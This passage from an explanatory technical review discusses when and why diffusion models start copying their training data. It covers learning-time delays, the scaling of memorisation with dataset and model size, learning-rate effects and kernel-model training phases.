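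Bonnaire and colleagues attribute the delay to spectral bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn the slowly varying parts of a function before the rapidly varying ones. The network therefore learns the smooth part of the empirical score long before the jagged part, which pulls samples towards individual training examples.

In a model whose output is linear in its parameters, we can calculate the delay. Gradient descent then reduces the error separately along a set of directions, each with its own eigenvalue λ. After training for a time τ, the share of the error that remains along a direction is

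e^(−λτ).

The learning time for each direction is the inverse of its eigenvalue, λ. At τ = 5, only 0.7% of the error remains in a direction with λ = 1, but 99.5% remains in one with λ = 0.001, where the error doesn't fall to 0.7% until τ = 5,000.

Bonnaire and colleagues calculated these eigenvalues for a two-layer network with p random, fixed units in its first layer, trained on n examples from a d-dimensional Gaussian. George, Veiga and Macris, in *Denoising Score Matching with Random Features*, had already derived the training and test errors that such a network reaches after unlimited training. If p is much larger than n, and n much larger than d, the eigenvalues that affect the loss form two groups:

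- There are d large eigenvalues, of order p/d. Along these directions, the network learns the true score.
- There are n small eigenvalues, of order p/n. Along these directions, it fits the individual examples.

In suitable units, the learning time is p/d divided by the eigenvalue, which is about 1 for the first group and about n/d for the second. With ten times as many examples, the model therefore takes ten times as long to overfit, but the same time to learn the true score.

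### Larger networks and text

Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, independently found the same proportionality in much larger networks. They trained U-Nets with about 500 million parameters on 2,048 to 16,384 images from CIFAR-10. After 262,144 steps, the share of generated images that were copies ranged from 1% for the largest training set to 100% for the smaller ones. With 16,384 images, the FID was lowest (5.4) at about the time overfitting began, when the network made no copies. The network had about ten parameters for every pixel value in its training set, so the absence of copies was probably not due to a lack of capacity.

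They found the same pattern in a 165-million-parameter text generator that learns to fill in hidden characters. They trained it on 64 to 1,024 passages of 256 characters each, and the time before it started copying grew in proportion to the number of passages.

Favero and colleagues also give a more general argument for the proportionality. At low noise, the Gaussian bumps around the training examples are separate, and each contains 1/n of the total probability. To copy an example, a model must learn the pull towards it, which matters only inside that example's bump. The training loss averages over all n bumps, so the more examples there are, the less the model gains from learning any one of these pulls. For a broad class of kernel methods, they show that learning the pull takes a time of at least order

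n/σ^ν,

where ν depends on how smooth the kernel is. Halving the noise level doubles this time if ν = 1 and quadruples it if ν = 2.

By the same reasoning, a model should learn the pull towards an image that appears 100 times about 100 times sooner.

### What a model has learned before it copies

Stopping before the first copies does not guarantee that a model has learned the whole distribution. Favero and colleagues studied this with artificial sequences from a branching grammar, much like the one Garnier-Brun and colleagues used, with v possible symbols at each level and m equally likely rules for expanding each symbol. To learn the rules of the lowest ℓ levels, a network needs about

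v · m^(ℓ+1)

training sequences.

With v = 16, m = 4 and three levels, learning the full grammar takes about 4,096 training sequences. A network trained on 256 sequences produced grammatical ones only when it was copying its training data. A network trained on 16,384 sequences produced new ones before it began to copy, and fewer than 15% of these were ungrammatical.

With m = 3 and five levels, the formula gives about 144, 432, 1,296, 3,888 and 11,664 sequences for the successive levels. A network trained on 1,024 sequences learned the two lowest levels before it started copying, but its output followed the rules of the two highest levels only when it copied training sequences. Its new sequences were therefore correct over short stretches but wrong as a whole. Favero and colleagues see a similar fault in models trained on 2,048 portraits, which generate faces that are coherent locally but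 not overall.

A larger training set contains enough information for the network to learn more of the levels, and it also delays copying, which gives the network more time to learn them.

### Too few parameters or too large a step

An older explanation is that networks generalise because they are too small to store their training data. Yoon and colleagues summed it up in the title of a 2023 paper, *Diffusion Probabilistic Models Generalize When They Fail to Memorize*. Their experiments and those of Gu and colleagues showed that models copy a small training set but stop copying once the set is large enough. The results for large networks show that a model with ample capacity can also produce new images, as long as training stops before it starts copying. Capacity still determines whether the model copies if training continues indefinitely.

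Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2025), in *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, try to predict the model size at which a diffusion model starts to copy its training examples. Their data come from Gaussian clusters, and their model is a denoiser built from M clusters whose positions and width it learns. If M equals the true number of clusters, the model can represent the true distribution. If M equals the number of training examples n, it can place a cluster of zero width on every example. For values of M in between, they hypothesise that a trained model copies if storing M of the examples would give a lower training loss than learning the true distribution.

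A simplified calculation at one noise level illustrates the comparison. Suppose the clusters are far apart and have unit variance in each of many dimensions d, and the noise level is σ = 0.5. The denoiser for the true distribution has an average squared error of 0.2d. A model that has stored M examples has almost no error on those, but for any other example it returns a stored one, with an error of about 2d. Its average error is

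2d(1 − M/n),

which is below 0.2d only if M is more than 90% of n. At this noise level, a model that can store half of its training set does better by learning the distribution than by copying.

The actual training loss combines many noise levels. Buchanan and colleagues calculated the crossover for this combined loss, and their calculation accurately predicted the size at which models trained by gradient descent switched to copying. However, each cluster in their model can store exactly one example, and no similarly simple rule converts a U-Net's parameter count into the number of photographs it can store.

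A large learning rate may also keep training from settling on the copying solution. Near a minimum where the loss has curvature c, a gradient step with learning rate η multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηc. If ηc is more than 2, the distance grows, so with η = 0.1 training can settle only where the curvature is below 20.

In *Taking a Big Step*, Wu, Marion and colleagues (2025) show that a close fit to the empirical score requires a sharply curved minimum, because that score is jagged. In Chen's example with training points at −1 and 1, the total change in the score's slope is 2/σ⁴, so halving the noise level σ multiplies it by 16. For one-dimensional data and two-layer ReLU networks, Wu and colleagues prove that training cannot settle arbitrarily close to the empirical score if the noise is low enough and the learning rate exceeds a threshold proportional to σ².

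In an experiment with ten training points in a plane, a learning rate of 0.05 gave samples close to those points. A rate of 2 gave samples that roughly followed a single Gaussian fitted to the points. Wu and colleagues note that a larger learning rate is not guaranteed to improve sample quality, and a single Gaussian would describe most data poorly.

Bonnaire and colleagues' calculation assumes infinitely small steps and still gives two separate learning times, so the delay they found does not require large steps.

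### A map of data, size and time

Bonnaire and colleagues combine these effects in a map of dataset size against model size, with three regions:

| Training set | Training stops once pictures are good | Training continues indefinitely |
|---|---|---|
| Very small (below about 330 faces in their experiments) | copies | copies |
| Larger, but small enough for the model to store | new pictures | copies |
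| Too large for the model to store | new pictures | new pictures |

The border between the first two rows barely moved as the network grew from 1 million to 16 million parameters. The border between the last two rows rises with model size, and in the random-feature calculation it lies where the number of examples equals the number of random units.

Training time determines how much of the middle region produces copies. Copying starts at 300 training steps per face, so a network trained for 800,000 steps, eight times as many as it needs to make good pictures, will copy if its training set has fewer than about 2,700 faces.

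### What the CIFAR-10 experiments add

Marion and Wu tested these predictions on CIFAR-10 by varying four settings one at a time: the number of training images (2,048 to 16,384), the size of the U-Net (3 million to 201 million parameters), the batch size (16 to 128 images) and the learning rate (0.00001 to 0.0004). They counted memorisation as starting when the test loss separates from the training loss. They measured fidelity by the smallest distance between generated and real images reached before that point.

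| Setting increased | Steps before memorisation begins | Best fidelity before then |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | more, in proportion | better |
| Parameters | fewer | better |
| Batch size | fewer, in inverse proportion | worse |
| Learning rate | do not fall in inverse proportion | better |

The first two rows are a problem for any theory in which generalisation depends only on the ratio of model size to dataset size. Using more training images or fewer parameters delays copying, but more images improve the generated pictures, while fewer parameters make them worse.

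The result for batch size conflicts with the earlier evidence on repetition. If doubling the batch halves the number of steps before memorisation begins, then memorisation begins after a fixed number of passes through the training set, as the repetition account predicts. Favero and colleagues report that the number of steps hardly changes between small batches and the full training set, and full-batch experiments by Bonnaire and colleagues also contradict a fixed number of passes. The results could be reconciled if larger batches speed up training by making each step less noisy, but only up to a certain size. This would fit the full-batch experiments but not the report that small batches make no difference. All three groups agree that the number of steps grows in proportion to the size of the dataset when the batch size is fixed.

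Marion and Wu also found, unexpectedly, that in a run with 2,048 images the distance between generated and real images fell, rose and then fell again during training. This double descent appeared whether they measured distance to the training images or the test images. They argue that classical double descent cannot explain it, because overfitting would have made the two distances diverge.

That argument is weaker than it looks, because the two distances stay almost equal even when a model makes near-copies, so they could hardly have diverged here. A better reason to treat this as a separate effect is that classical double descent concerns errors on test examples, and Marion and Wu report no second fall in the denoising loss on test images.

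They checked whether the network was learning to remove different levels of noise at different times, but found no meaningful pattern. They did not see the double descent in similar experiments on ImageNet, though they point out that it is visible in Bonnaire and colleagues' results for 1,024 faces.

### Overfitting without copying

The idealised network in *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (August 2026), whose parameters barely move, behaves like a kernel method. When the number of examples is proportional to the number of dimensions, its training has three phases:

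1. In a time proportional to the number of dimensions, the model learns how strongly the data vary in each direction. Its error on new examples reaches a minimum, after which the model gradually loses what it has learned.
2. Over a much longer period, the training loss falls to almost zero. The model corrects its output in a narrow region around each training example, but elsewhere it treats the whole input as noise and returns the average of the data.
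3. After a time that grows faster than any power of the number of dimensions, it reaches the empirical score and copies.

The average squared error on new examples doubles from the second phase to the third because the model now returns an unrelated training example, which is as far from the average as the true answer is.

A model in the second phase does not copy training examples, because in high dimensions a sample being generated almost never enters the narrow regions around them. The paper proves this for the first phase and the beginning of the second, and shows that the samples follow a Gaussian distribution.

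These phases could produce a double descent in sample quality. The samples would first approach the real data, then move away as the model loses what it has learned, and finally match the training set. The distances in the CIFAR-10 run changed in the same order, although the cause may be different.

Copying begins much sooner in experiments than the theory predicts. In the kernel model, the corrections around training examples start to form after a time proportional to the number of examples, but copying takes far longer. In the U-Nets of Bonnaire and colleagues, overfitting and copying both began after times proportional to the size of the training set, with copying somewhat later. The proportional times in the simplified theories therefore explain the start of overfitting better than the start of copying. U-Nets may copy so much sooner because, unlike these kernel methods, they learn their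 own features and process images locally.

### How much the delay explains

Marion and Wu think this delay largely explains why large diffusion models don't copy. The evidence that the delay grows in proportion to the size of the dataset is strong. Three groups found this in networks of 1 million to 500 million parameters, and one of them found it in text as well as images. At 300 steps per image, the delay for two billion images would be 600 billion steps. This figure is extrapolated from small greyscale images of faces, but it is so large that even if it were far off, training would end before copying became widespread.

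This explanation is less complete for individual images, because it describes the average training image and does not predict which images a model will copy early. Duplicates should be easier to learn, but Imagen also reproduced a few unusual images that appeared only once in its training data.

Stopping early may also fail to prevent milder forms of memorisation. In *Early-stopping Too Late?*, Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues point out that it offers no explicit guarantee against memorisation. In their 2026 experiments, they found that samples were biased towards the training data before the test loss reached its minimum.

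The delay before copying explains why generated samples are new, but not why they look realistic. The kernel model takes even longer to copy than a U-Net, yet it generates only Gaussian samples, which would not look like photographs. The grammar experiments show what networks learn before they copy, but only for artificial data whose levels of rules are known in advance. Photographs have no such list of rules to check a network against.
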